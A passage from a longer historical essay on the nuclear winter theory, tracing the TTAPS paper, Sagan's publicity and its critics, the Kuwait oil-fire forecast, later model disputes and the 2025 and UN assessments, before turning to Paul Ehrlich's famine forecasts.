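*Nuclear winter*, the TTAPS paper in the journal *Science*, estimated that many wars of several thousand megatons would reduce daylight to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. In its baseline scenario, land temperatures in the northern hemisphere fell to an average of −23°C after three weeks. The abstract describes the results as "necessarily imprecise".

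The authors calculated the smoke by multiplying the area burned, the fuel per square centimetre, and the fraction of the fuel that rose as smoke. In the baseline war, 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities burned, with 10 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and 1.1% of the fuel, about 13 million tonnes, became smoke. The suburbs held only 1.5 grams per square centimetre, but 230,000 square kilometres of them burned, and 3.6% of the fuel, about 124 million tonnes, became smoke. Forest fires supplied most of the rest.

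The 100-megaton attack on cities produced a winter similar to the baseline war's with one fiftieth of the explosive force, because smoke from burning cities caused most of the cooling. Maccabee counted only about twice as many explosions above cities in the baseline war. The authors also assumed that 3.3% of inner-city fuel would become smoke in the smaller war, three times the baseline figure. The scenario required 1,000 warheads all aimed at cities, but Martin points out that many people took the result to mean that any 100-megaton war would cause a nuclear winter. He thought that any realistic military use of 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities.

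TTAPS used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air where conditions vary with height but not from place to place. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), a report to Congress by Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, described the model's limitations. TTAPS had to spread all the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the start, so temperatures fell faster than they would in reality. The model could not represent coastlines, or the heat that winds carry inland from the sea. TTAPS also assumed that smoke would leave a badly disturbed atmosphere as quickly as it leaves a normal one, although it might leave faster or more slowly.

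Smoke spread evenly also blocks more sunlight than the same amount in patches. A uniform cloud with an optical depth of 2 lets through 14% of overhead sunlight. If the same smoke covers only half the area, at an optical depth of 4, the other half gets full sunlight and the average rises to 51%. Maccabee used this point to argue that the study amounted to a worst case.

Sagan acknowledged some of these limits. He wrote that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30%, from 40°C to 30°C, but he left out this correction for "a small margin of safety". He also wrote that the cold might last longer than the model showed. Rain might be slow to remove smoke that fires had carried into the dry air several kilometres up, and warm air above cold air would slow the particles' fall. These qualifications appeared in a policy journal but were much less prominent in the version that most of the public saw.

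### From a closed review to a Sunday magazine

The authors first showed their work to nearly 100 other scientists at a closed review in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 22 to 26 April 1983. The atmospheric scientist Michael MacCracken later told Martin that, after receiving comments on a draft, the authors corrected a factor-of-two error in the smoke density. They also cut the baseline war from 10,000 megatons to 5,000. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted winter stayed the same.

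That month the organisers of a conference planned for the autumn hired the public relations firm Porter & Novelli. According to Reason, the campaign cost $100,000, and the firm tried to get nuclear winter into Parade magazine and onto Phil Donahue's television talk show.

Sagan published *Nuclear Winter* (1983) on 30 October in Parade, a supplement to Sunday newspapers across the United States. He told readers that temperatures would drop to −25°C and stay below freezing for months, "even for a summer war", and that the 100-megaton attack would be almost as bad. He wrote that more than 100 scientists had carefully examined the results and that only "points of detail" remained in dispute. He also saw "a real possibility" that humanity would become extinct. He did warn that he and his colleagues might have missed something and that the real effects might be milder.

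The conference opened in Washington the next day. Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* describes Sagan telling scientists and reporters that he wished his news were "only a ghost story" for Halloween. Scientists in Moscow took part by television link. The ecologist Paul Ehrlich was less careful than Sagan and told the audience that after a full-scale war, "odds are you can kiss the Northern Hemisphere good-bye".

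On 20 November the ABC network showed *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, to about 100 million people. The producers had shot it in 1982, before TTAPS existed, and it showed blast, fire, radiation sickness and the collapse of society, but not nuclear winter. Sagan talked about nuclear winter in a televised discussion straight after the broadcast. The film probably made viewers more receptive to his warning, but we can't judge from its emotional impact how persuasive they found the climate theory.

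*Science* published the TTAPS paper on 23 December, nearly eight weeks after *Parade*. In a companion paper on the biological effects, Ehrlich, Sagan and 18 others wrote that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Sagan's essay on policy ran in the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs*, a journal read by diplomats and officials. In 1984 the conference speakers turned their talks into a book, *The Cold and the Dark*.

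The Foreign Affairs essay went furthest beyond the climate calculations. Sagan proposed a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war would set off a climatic catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads, so he urged them to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of that. He also argued that a large first strike would be suicidal, because the smoke would reach the attacker's country even if the victim never fired back.

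### How other scientists judged the theory

Scientists began to criticise the paper as soon as they could read it. *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, collected their main objections. Besides the missing geography, critics objected that TTAPS had modelled a planet that was all land or all ocean, and had used average yearly temperatures instead of following the seasons. It had also ignored the thunderclouds that fire plumes can form, which rain out some of the smoke at once. The TTAPS authors accepted these weaknesses and agreed that the subject needed more research.

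Some of the input figures were also doubtful. Small and Bush, two researchers working for the Defense Department, examined 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, accounting for local weather and vegetation. They calculated that wildfires would produce 30 times less smoke in July than TTAPS had estimated, and almost 300 times less in January. This was a serious correction, but it did not apply to smoke from cities.

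The National Academy of Sciences published its own assessment in December 1984. The publicity did not prompt this study, because a small Academy panel had recommended it after a meeting in April 1982 and the Defense Department had agreed to pay for it in 1983, before the Parade article. The study, the National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), devotes about 70 pages to fires alone.

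The Academy's panel assumed a 6,500-megaton war in summer and concluded that severe, long-lasting cooling was plausible. GAO reports that the panel predicted a fall in land temperature of 50 to 77°F. Thermometer readings of 10 and 25°C equal 50 and 77°F, so the panel probably meant a fall of 10 to 25°C, which GAO converted as if the figures were readings. The panel would not commit to any specific number and treated its estimates only as a sign of how serious the effects might be.

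Both sides said this report supported them. Turco said it "legitimizes" the theory, and Sagan presented it as an endorsement. Jonathan Katz, a physicist on the panel, objected in a letter to the New York Times that the problem "does not need partisans claiming that it is settled". The report in effect recognised nuclear winter as a legitimate research subject but cast doubt on anyone who offered exact forecasts.

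SCOPE, an environmental committee of the International Council of Scientific Unions, finished a larger study in September 1985. Scientists from many countries, including the Soviet Union, had worked on it for three years. SCOPE avoided minimum and worst-case assumptions and looked for a "middle ground". It concluded that a large war's indirect effects, above all on food, could harm more people worldwide than the explosions themselves. This was strong support, though not fully independent, because Turco and Ackerman were two of the six scientists who wrote the volume on climate.

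In June 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two climate scientists who had done important early work on the theory, published a milder estimate in Foreign Affairs. *Nuclear winter reappraised* concluded that "nuclear autumn" better described the likely effects. Opponents treated this as a retraction. Schneider rejected that reading in a letter to the Wall Street Journal, and he and Thompson maintained that the basic points about nuclear winter still stood. Even this milder cooling could ruin harvests if it came during the growing season.

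In November 1986, *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies*, a paper in *Nature*, concluded that published estimates of the smoke were still consistent with either minor or massive effects on climate.

The TTAPS group reviewed the evidence themselves in 1990. In newer three-dimensional models, a full-scale war in midsummer cooled land in the northern mid-latitudes by 10 to 20°C on average, and by up to 35°C in places. A war in winter cooled it by only several degrees. The group had lowered some of their estimates of how much fuel would burn, cutting the one for building timber by at least half, but had raised their estimate of the soot from each tonne of fuel by a factor of five or six. Soot also turned out to be poor at forming raindrops, so they expected rain to remove less of it at the start.

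To find the optical depth, they multiplied the soot that escaped early rain by the light-absorbing area of each gram, then divided by the area of the northern hemisphere. With 105 million tonnes of soot, a 20% loss to rain and 7 square metres per gram, this gives:

τ = (105 × 10¹² g × 0.8 × 7 m²/g) ÷ (2.55 × 10¹⁴ m²) ≈ 2.3

Their 1983 figure had been about 1.4. But the inputs were so uncertain that the new estimate could have been anywhere from 0.24 to 10.4.

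Turco and colleagues wrote that the changes had largely cancelled out and that the predicted effects had changed little. This is true of the smoke, but it makes the original temperature predictions look more accurate than they were. When they compared the models, they halved the cooling from their 1983 all-land calculation to allow for the oceans. Parade's readers had seen the unadjusted prediction that land temperatures would fall to −25°C, nearly 40°C below the yearly average the model started from.

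The basic mechanism, the importance of burning cities and the danger to countries far from the fighting all survived these reviews. The predictions of near-uniform darkness and deep cold in every season did not, and neither did the idea of a sharp threshold. Most scientists told GAO that any threshold would depend on the amount of smoke and dust in the atmosphere, not the number of warheads.

### Announcing the result before publishing it

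Some scientists objected that nuclear winter was publicized before it appeared in a journal, and even a perfect model would not have satisfied them. Rowland, Molina and Farman all published their ozone findings in journals before taking them to the public. Sagan presented his result to millions of people when most atmospheric scientists could not yet check the calculations. Maccabee wrote that paying for publicity before publication was more typical of stock-market manipulation than of honest inquiry.

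Some critics had no obvious political motive. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, reproduces comments by two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. George Rathjens called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" that he could remember. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". Sagan had consulted Rathjens, whom he thanked in his *Foreign Affairs* essay for discussing or reviewing an early version.

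TTAPS went through both the April meeting and the normal review process at *Science*, so the accusation that it avoided peer review goes too far. Sagan's claims of agreement are harder to defend. When he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that there appeared to be "no significant disagreement in the conclusions", few people outside the review had been able to examine them.

Sagan justified not waiting partly by arguing that scientists had repeatedly underestimated nuclear weapons. In 1954 an American test on Bikini Atoll had about twice the expected force, and fallout harmed children on an island more than 200 kilometres away. Nobody realised until the 1970s that large explosions could damage the ozone layer. He wrote that caution usually works well in science, but that it is less clear what counts as cautious when billions of lives are at stake. He also thought the danger could deter a first strike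 only if political leaders knew about it.

These reasons justify telling governments and the public quickly, but they do not explain why he needed to publish in *Parade* eight weeks before *Science*, since nobody expected those weeks to determine whether a war broke out.

### Joining the finding to disarmament

Sagan called deep cuts in nuclear weapons an "apparently inescapable conclusion" of the research. The theory alone could not establish that cuts were needed, because people who accepted it could still disagree about how to prevent a war. Weinberger told Congress that the possible effects on climate only confirmed the need for a strong deterrent. He added that missile defences, which President Reagan had proposed in March 1983 as the Strategic Defense Initiative, might one day remove the threat.

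Maccabee made a more detailed case from the right. He argued that if burning cities caused the winter, countries should aim smaller, more accurate weapons at military targets, and build shelters and missile defences. He added that a freeze on new weapons would keep the older, dirtier ones in service. Maccabee had been president of a group that promoted civil defence, but his point about targeting followed from the TTAPS results. Sagan had anticipated this point. He agreed that small warheads that burrowed underground before exploding might not cause a nuclear winter, but called them "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon", because a country could use them without fear of a nuclear winter at home.

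The organisers of the Washington conference tried to keep policy out of the discussion. When the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked whether a first strike would be suicidal, Sagan replied that this was a policy question. Pressed again, he said that if "Nation A" attacked "Nation B", Nation A would have committed suicide. Martin uses this exchange to show how hard it was to keep science and policy apart. He thought the scientists had much to gain from the distinction, because they had authority on the atmosphere but very little on military strategy.

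Martin sympathised with the peace movement but criticised both the theory and the movement's enthusiasm for it. He argued that the choice of scenarios, the sharp threshold and the emphasis on temperatures far from the sea all pushed readers towards Sagan's policy. He thought Ehrlich's paper had not explained how everyone could die, including people in Tasmania, which has hydroelectric power, large flocks of sheep and an ocean around it. In his view, blast, heat and fallout were already reason enough to prevent a nuclear war, and peace activists who relied on nuclear winter had simply put their trust in a new group of experts.

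He was nearly as critical of the theory's opponents, who had built no models of their own and had compared the smoke to volcanic dust, which absorbs much less sunlight. He thought much of the disagreement arose because the two sides had different ideas of what they had to prove. The TTAPS paper tried to show that a catastrophe was possible, while its critics wanted to know what was most likely. Both are reasonable questions, but Parade's readers could easily confuse the two.

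### The attacks on Sagan

The public came to see nuclear winter as Sagan's theory. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that he was not a major scientific contributor to TTAPS, though he knew the research well. The group needed his fame and contacts. Three of the authors worked at a NASA laboratory whose director feared angering the Reagan administration, and Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections to the work. But people who disliked Sagan could dismiss the theory along with him. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley called him "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me".

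Sagan's best-known scientific opponent was Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. Sagan had opened his Foreign Affairs essay with Teller's 1947 remark that an atomic war might endanger human survival. By 1984 Teller thought the new claims were exaggerated, and both men testified before Congress. Teller's main scientific objection was that he doubted smoke could stay in the lower atmosphere for months. The atmosphere contains about 10,000 times as much water as the smoke the baseline war would produce, and rain and evaporation replace that water roughly every week. Later work weakened this argument by showing that fresh soot resists being washed out by rain and that sunlight can lift it above the weather. Teller also had a stake in the outcome as a leading supporter of the Strategic Defense Initiative.

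In 1984 the astronomer Robert Jastrow and other physicists who supported the missile defence initiative founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which later disputed the science of ozone loss. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, argue that supporters of missile defence attacked Sagan first and then science in general. Nuclear winter was a problem for these supporters because even a defence that stopped most missiles might let through enough to burn many cities. But Jastrow and his colleagues set up the institute to defend the missile defence programme, which thousands of other scientists opposed for technical reasons, so its founding was not simply a backlash against Sagan.

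Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, made the most direct attack. In his Wall Street Journal article *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (1986), he quoted Sagan's own rule that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence". In a longer version for another magazine, he accused the theory's supporters of presenting conjecture as fact for political reasons, and quoted several eminent scientists who seemed to agree.

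Martin wrote to the scientists to check their quotations. Katz confirmed that he had called the theory "humbug". Freeman Dyson did not believe he had called TTAPS "an absolutely atrocious piece of science", and Richard Feynman could not remember whether his quotation was accurate. Victor Weisskopf thought he might have called the science "unreliable", but not "terrible". The TTAPS authors were no more careful in their reply. Turco described Seitz as a "stock investment consultant" who had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed paper, but Martin found that Seitz had a Harvard appointment and had published such papers.

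In 1992, members of the National Academy of Sciences voted down Sagan's nomination, and many people believe they did so to punish him for his public work. His supporters blamed jealousy, while some opponents said that his research did not merit election. Writers have since used the term "Sagan effect" for the idea that scientists who become famous lose the respect of their colleagues, who assume that popular scientists are weaker researchers.

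The evidence linking the vote to nuclear winter is weak. Members voted in private, more than eight years after the Parade article, and Sagan was already a television star when he wrote it. His failed forecast about the Kuwait oil fires was also still recent. Advocacy did not always keep a scientist out of the Academy, since members had elected Rowland while he was campaigning against CFCs. The American Physical Society gave Crutzen, Birks and all five TTAPS authors an award for physics in the public interest, so physicists did not reject the nuclear winter researchers as a group. In 1994 the Academy gave Sagan its Public Welfare Medal for the public work that many believed had prevented his election two years earlier.

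## Nuclear winter's research money and lasting reputation

On 15 September 1982, more than a year before Sagan's article in *Parade*, a House subcommittee held a hearing about smoke from a nuclear war in response to a paper that Crutzen and Birks had published that June. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had also studied how a nuclear war would affect the atmosphere. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, count both among the government's early work on the subject. Their review comes from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the US military.

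GAO dates the first federal funding for nuclear winter research to fiscal 1983, which ended a month before the Parade article. By then the Defense Department had also requested the Academy's assessment. The publicity therefore did not create the research programme. In February 1984, less than four months after the article, President Reagan's science adviser asked federal agencies to draw up a joint research plan. The timing suggests that the publicity helped the programme grow, but *Science* had published the TTAPS paper in December 1983, and that alone may have prompted the request.

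### A budget taken from other programmes

In fiscal 1985 the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation together put about $3.5 million into nuclear winter research. The committee that drafted the joint plan offered the White House several budgets for the following year. It had also considered asking for as much as $50 million in new money over five years.

| Budget for fiscal 1986 | Existing research | Increase | Total |
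|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No increase | $3.5 million | $0 | $3.5 million |
| Middle option | $3.5 million | $4.0 million | $7.5 million |
| Largest option | $3.5 million | $10.5 million | $14.0 million |
| Approved budget | $3.5 million | $2.0 million | $5.5 million |

The agencies took the whole $5.5 million from their other programmes, perhaps partly because officials finished the plan late in the preparation of the 1986 budget. The Defense and Energy Departments contributed $2.5 million each, and the National Science Foundation contributed $500,000. The total was small for a danger that Sagan had said might end the human species. NASA alone had received $7.5 million for ozone research ten years earlier.

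Research on large fires suffered most from the small budget. The largest option had included $2.5 million for field studies of fires, compared with $150,000 in 1985. Observing one large fire and measuring its smoke from aircraft cost between $400,000 and $1 million, and some scientists told GAO that an extra $2 million could not pay for useful work of this kind. An official at the Defense Nuclear Agency said the agency still planned large fire experiments. The 1986 programme also left out research on crops and other living things, although SCOPE had just concluded that hunger could harm more people than the explosions.

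The agencies said they intended to fund research until 1990 but did not say how much they would spend. Scientists warned that the programme could lose experts if they saw no long-term commitment. The White House science office, which coordinated the programme, thought the budget was adequate. It also complained that the discussion of defence policy in GAO's report gave the theory more validity than it deserved. The office accepted nuclear winter as a legitimate subject for research but did not find the theory credible enough to influence policy.

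### Why the studies stopped

Scouras and colleagues reviewed studies up to 2020 that traced smoke from a nuclear war to its effects on climate, along with a selection of policy papers. Publications were never numerous. They peaked soon after 1983, fell to one or two a year by 1987, and nearly stopped from 1994 to 2006. The review found only eleven comprehensive climate studies from the first eight years or so, by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Australia. The review left out papers on a single step, such as how much smoke a fire produces, so it misses some of the work the federal programme paid for.

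The review offers four explanations for why the US government lost interest: the Cold War ended, nobody agreed on what policy should follow, the science remained uncertain, and the subject was political from the start. The publication dates support some of these explanations better than others.

Scouras and colleagues favour the end of the Cold War as the explanation for the decline in publications. This fits the lull after 1994, when a large nuclear war seemed unlikely and interest in all nuclear subjects had declined, but not the earlier fall to one or two publications a year by 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall opened and four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Better relations between the superpowers may have contributed to the earlier fall, and so may the fact that the Academy and SCOPE had finished their assessments by then.

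Officials had less reason to pay for research because there was no agreed policy. Deep cuts in nuclear weapons would have required every nuclear power to cooperate, and many in the Defense Department thought a large arsenal was essential to deterrence. This disagreement may explain why the research had little effect on policy, but it doesn't explain why the research stopped when it did, because people disagreed just as sharply when publications peaked as they did ten years later.

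The science of nuclear winter was uncertain throughout. At first this was a reason to fund research, since the Academy's 1984 assessment called for work to reduce the uncertainty. The milder estimates of 1986 may have made the danger seem less urgent, at about the time publications fell. But scientists had not disproved the theory when the research stopped, and models in the early 1990s still predicted severe cooling after a large nuclear war.

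The subject became political with the Parade article, before publications peaked and before the government approved its joint research plan. If Sagan's advocacy drove researchers away, it took several years to do so. Scouras and colleagues make the narrower claim that the theory's politics gave some officials "a ready excuse" to ignore it. This may help explain why the administration approved so little money, but it cannot explain why the research continued through the fiercest years of the argument and almost disappeared after it died down.

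### The Kuwait oil fires

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990 and threatened to set fire to the country's oil wells if war came. In November, King Hussein of Jordan warned that carbon dioxide from the fires would speed up global warming. Sagan expected cooling instead. On 22 January 1991, as the first wells burned, he told viewers of ABC's *Nightline* that the effects would be "very similar" to those of Tambora, an Indonesian volcano that erupted in 1815. Parts of North America and Europe had almost no summer in 1816, and harvests failed. According to Discover (1992), Sagan said that serious suffering "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia, and perhaps for much of the northern hemisphere.

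Sagan gave more detail on 30 January in a Los Angeles Times opinion article, *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991). He wrote that smoke might cover all of South Asia, and possibly 20 to 40% of the northern hemisphere. It would dim the sunlight about as much as Tambora's cloud had, make droughts more frequent and bring frosts in spring and summer. A single freezing night could destroy the Asian rice crop. Sagan acknowledged that the smoke would not rise as high as the volcanic particles had and that he could not be certain of the cooling. But he thought the danger to the food supply of hundreds of millions of people was "likely enough" to affect both sides' war plans.

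Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that month that Sagan expected any disruption to be far less serious than the nuclear winter he had described to Congress. But he and Richard Turco, his TTAPS colleague, had based the forecast on the same ideas, chiefly that sunlight would loft black smoke. Turco thought a thin layer of smoke could spread across the hemisphere and that the Middle East could cool by as much as 5°F (3°C) on average. The main worry was that even slight cooling over Tibet would weaken the monsoon.

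Other scientists predicted much smaller effects. Richard Small, who had earlier shown that TTAPS overestimated the smoke from wildfires, expected most of the Kuwait smoke to rise only about 3 kilometres. British and German teams predicted local cooling with no effect on the monsoon. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, a 1991 report in *Science*, describes a forecast by Michael MacCracken of Livermore that even the worst plausible fires would produce a cloud about as severe as smog on a bad day at Los Angeles airport.

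The sceptics were much closer to the truth. Most of the smoke rose only about 3 kilometres, though some reached about 6. The Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) put the height needed for a nuclear winter at seven or eight miles, or 11 to 13 kilometres. Hobbs and Radke, in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, reported that the smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of the sun's radiation in parts of the Gulf but probably had "insignificant global effects". Temperatures in Kuwait were at times 20°F (11°C) below normal, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record. The monsoon did not fail, and one later simulation suggested that smoke particles had increased the rain in parts of India.

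The fires were still a poor test of nuclear winter as a whole. Hobbs and Radke estimated that the fires produced about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day in the spring of 1991. At that rate, they would have produced less than 1 million tonnes between 22 January and 6 November, when firefighters put out the last one. That is under 1% of the 105 million tonnes in Turco and colleagues' 1990 calculation for a nuclear war.

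They did test some assumptions about smoke. The soot was only about half as dark as researchers had expected, possibly because salt or water vapour had mixed with it, so it absorbed less heat and rose less. The particles also mixed with water instead of repelling it, which probably helped rain remove them. Researchers told Discover that they would have to revise the figures for smoke and lofting in nuclear winter models, though the basic theory would not change. It is unclear how far these corrections apply to burning cities, because cities contain different fuels and their fires can merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire that draws in wind from every side.

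Later wildfires showed that smoke can reach the stratosphere. *Wildfire-driven thunderstorms cause a volcano-like stratospheric injection of smoke* estimates that five thunderstorms created by fires in the Pacific Northwest carried 100,000 to 300,000 tonnes of particles there in 2017. Satellites also detected smoke in the stratosphere after the Australian fires of 2019–20, and *Australian wildfires cause the largest stratospheric warming since Pinatubo* suggests that some of it may have got there by self-lofting. These observations support one step of the theory, but they do not show how much soot burning cities would send up.

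Sagan's forecast was a false alarm, and it gave journalists a reason to doubt other warnings. Discover magazine asked whether anyone should listen when the same kind of modellers warned about global warming. Turco blamed television, where "all the contingencies get dropped out". That excuses only part of the mistake, because Sagan had room for his qualifications in the Los Angeles Times and still called a threat to the food of hundreds of millions of people likely enough to act on. The forecast cannot have caused the decline in nuclear winter research that had already happened by 1987. It may have contributed to the lull after 1994, but the Cold War had also ended by then.

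### Smaller wars and new funders

Research revived in 2007, when a group with several scientists from the 1980s research simulated a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The group included Brian Toon of the University of Colorado, who had co-written the TTAPS paper, and Alan Robock of Rutgers University. Their climate models linked the atmosphere with the oceans and could cover many years. In these models, even this smaller war cooled the Earth by an average of 1.25°C for years and reduced rain and snowfall by 10%.

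The group also re-examined a war between the United States and Russia. In the larger of its two cases, with 150 million tonnes of smoke, the simulated world cooled by 7 to 8°C and precipitation fell by 45%. A different climate model gave similar results in 2019. These studies supported the TTAPS claim that a large war could be catastrophic for countries far from the fighting, but they assumed the amount of smoke, so they did not establish how much would reach the stratosphere.

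The money came from different sources than in the 1980s. The National Science Foundation paid for some of the early work through grants not specifically for nuclear winter. Later funders included a disarmament task force in the Swiss foreign ministry, Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons, and Open Philanthropy, a private American grant-maker. Several of these funders had an interest in disarmament, and many of the scientists called for it in their papers, as Sagan had. The funding allowed the research to continue, but it also let opponents repeat their complaint that the work served a cause.

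The US government showed little interest at first. Congress held no hearings on the new studies, and Scouras and colleagues found no sign of public interest from India or Pakistan, even though the studies modeled fires in their cities. Starting in 2018, the two main American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, published their own studies, funded by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees them.

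### Why three groups disagree

All three groups studied the same war between India and Pakistan. In 2014 the Rutgers and Colorado scientists and their colleagues calculated that the war would cool the world by about 1.1°C in the first year and by 1.6°C after five years. In 2018 the Los Alamos group used the same climate model but found no nuclear winter in any of its simulations. The group predicted modest changes for a few years and thought longer effects were unlikely.

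The Rutgers and Colorado group and Los Alamos disagreed mainly about how high the smoke would rise. The first group assumed that much of it would start in the upper part of the lower atmosphere, from which sunlight could lift it into the stratosphere. In Los Alamos's detailed simulation of a fire, most of the smoke stayed too low to last. In 2019 Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that this fire was not typical of a dense South Asian city. They thought a real fire there would have more fuel and might become a firestorm, which would send more smoke high into the atmosphere.

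The results of Livermore's 2020 study fell between those of Los Alamos and those of Rutgers and Colorado. Like Los Alamos, Livermore simulated the fires and followed the smoke upwards, but in its simulations more smoke reached high altitudes, so the climate cooled more than Los Alamos had found. The cooling was shorter than Rutgers and Colorado had predicted. Livermore also varied the amount of fuel to see how it affected the height of the smoke. The dispute depends on what is in the target cities and how they burn, so better climate models alone cannot settle it.

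In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) attributes the split largely to institutions. He argues that weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that depends on being able to strike first, and that this strategy looks less credible if the smoke would harm the attacker too. Ross, who openly sides with the universities, also criticises the laboratories for not working with university scientists. His account fits Los Alamos better than Livermore, whose scientists depend on the same funder but found larger effects.

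Scouras and colleagues, who are more even-handed, found that scientists and policy analysts on both sides hold positions on nuclear winter that closely match their positions on nuclear weapons. They also worry that so few people work on the subject that a paper's only competent reviewers may belong to the same small group. Both problems make it harder for outsiders to know whom to trust, though neither shows that a particular result is wrong.

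### The 2025 assessment and the UN panel

In a 2021 defence law, Congress ordered a new assessment of nuclear war's effects on the environment. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* appeared in June 2025, forty years after the Academy's first major report on nuclear winter. The National Nuclear Security Administration paid for it. The committee did not consider radioactive fallout.

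The committee found that studies largely agree that the whole world will cool substantially if fires put a great deal of soot into the upper atmosphere, but disagree on whether so much soot would get that high. The uncertainty grows at each later step, from climate to crops to food supplies, so the committee thought the harm from any particular war could not be estimated precisely. It mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible. It mainly proposed that federal agencies support projects that compare the models with one another. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the organisation also called for more attention to the "realm of possible outcomes" and less to extreme cases.

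This is close to the Academy's cautious verdict of 1984. In the forty years since, climate models have improved much more than scientists' knowledge of burning cities. The theory has kept enough standing for Congress to demand a review of it, but no one has clearly shown that it changed American nuclear policy.

A second assessment is under way at the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to create an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, 36 years after the last UN study of this kind. UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, reports that 144 countries voted in favour and Britain, France and Russia voted against. The United States abstained, and China was the only nuclear-armed country to support the panel. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists seven areas of research, including climate, radiation, farming, public health and economics.

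The 21 members come from more than one side of the dispute. They include Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist who told the National Academies committee in 2023 that researchers must be "very even handed". The deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki. In Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, he says he hopes the panel will show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". The remark goes well beyond the 2025 assessment's findings, and critics could use it to argue that he had made up his mind before the work began.

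The panel consulted governments and campaign groups in New York in April 2026 and scheduled a session in Geneva for September. In November, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, described the panel's work as continuing. The panel must report to the General Assembly in 2027.

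## Two cases for comparison: population forecasts and asteroid films

The warnings about pesticides, ozone and nuclear winter all had substantial science behind them and met strong opposition, so it is hard to separate the effects of the publicity from those of the evidence or the opposition. Two other cases help because each lacks one of these features. The biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast mass famine in the 1970s, which did not happen. In 1998 two Hollywood films dramatised the danger of a comet or asteroid hitting the Earth, and few people objected. These two cases were picked for their differences, so they cannot prove a general rule, and neither can the famous successes.

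### The famines Ehrlich predicted

Ehrlich, a Stanford butterfly specialist who later spoke at the nuclear winter conference, set out his forecast in a 1967 magazine article. The Washington Post reprinted the article in March 1968. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), a hostile obituary, reports that Democratic senator Joseph Tydings praised it the next day. *The Population Bomb*, which Ehrlich wrote with his wife Anne, came out in 1968 and became a bestseller.

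Ehrlich wrote that "hundreds of millions of people" would starve to death in the 1970s, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Later editions moved the famines to the 1980s, as Dixon (2017) notes in *#EarthDay2017 Are We Prepared for Overpopulation?*

Famines killed millions of people after 1968, but none reached the scale Ehrlich had forecast, and the world's death rate fell. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Real Population Bomb* puts the rise in food production per person at 26.5% over forty years, and argues that none of the famines in that time was caused by world food output falling behind population. The institute also ran the website blaming Rachel Carson for malaria deaths, so it is not a neutral source. But Ehrlich agreed that there was more food than he had expected.

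Forty years after the book, Paul Ehrlich said in Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich* that the green revolution, in which farmers in poor countries adopted high-yielding wheat and rice along with more fertiliser and irrigation, had succeeded beyond his expectations. This explains his error but does not excuse his certainty that nothing could be done. Farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting the new wheat when the book appeared, so it did not avert the famines by frightening people into action.

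Ehrlich also argued that much of the suffering he predicted had occurred. In a letter quoted in Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism*, he estimated that at least 200 million people had starved to death since 1968, and cited a United Nations figure of more than five million children dying of hunger and malnutrition every year. Reason accepted the numbers but pointed out that Ehrlich had predicted far worse. His total covers more than three decades, whereas he had forecast hundreds of millions of deaths in a single decade. It also seems to consist largely of deaths from chronic hunger, which was already widespread in 1968.

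Ehrlich's broader defence was that scientists have a responsibility to speak out, as Kovarik (2026) explains in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*. Rowland gave much the same reason for campaigning against CFCs. But Rowland had worked out how the gases would destroy ozone, while Ehrlich's forecast depended on farming and economics, which were outside his speciality.

### The wager with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon believed that people respond to shortages by finding new supplies, inventing substitutes and using less. In 1980 he and Ehrlich agreed to test their views with a bet on the prices of raw materials. If population growth was making the materials scarcer, their prices should rise faster than inflation.

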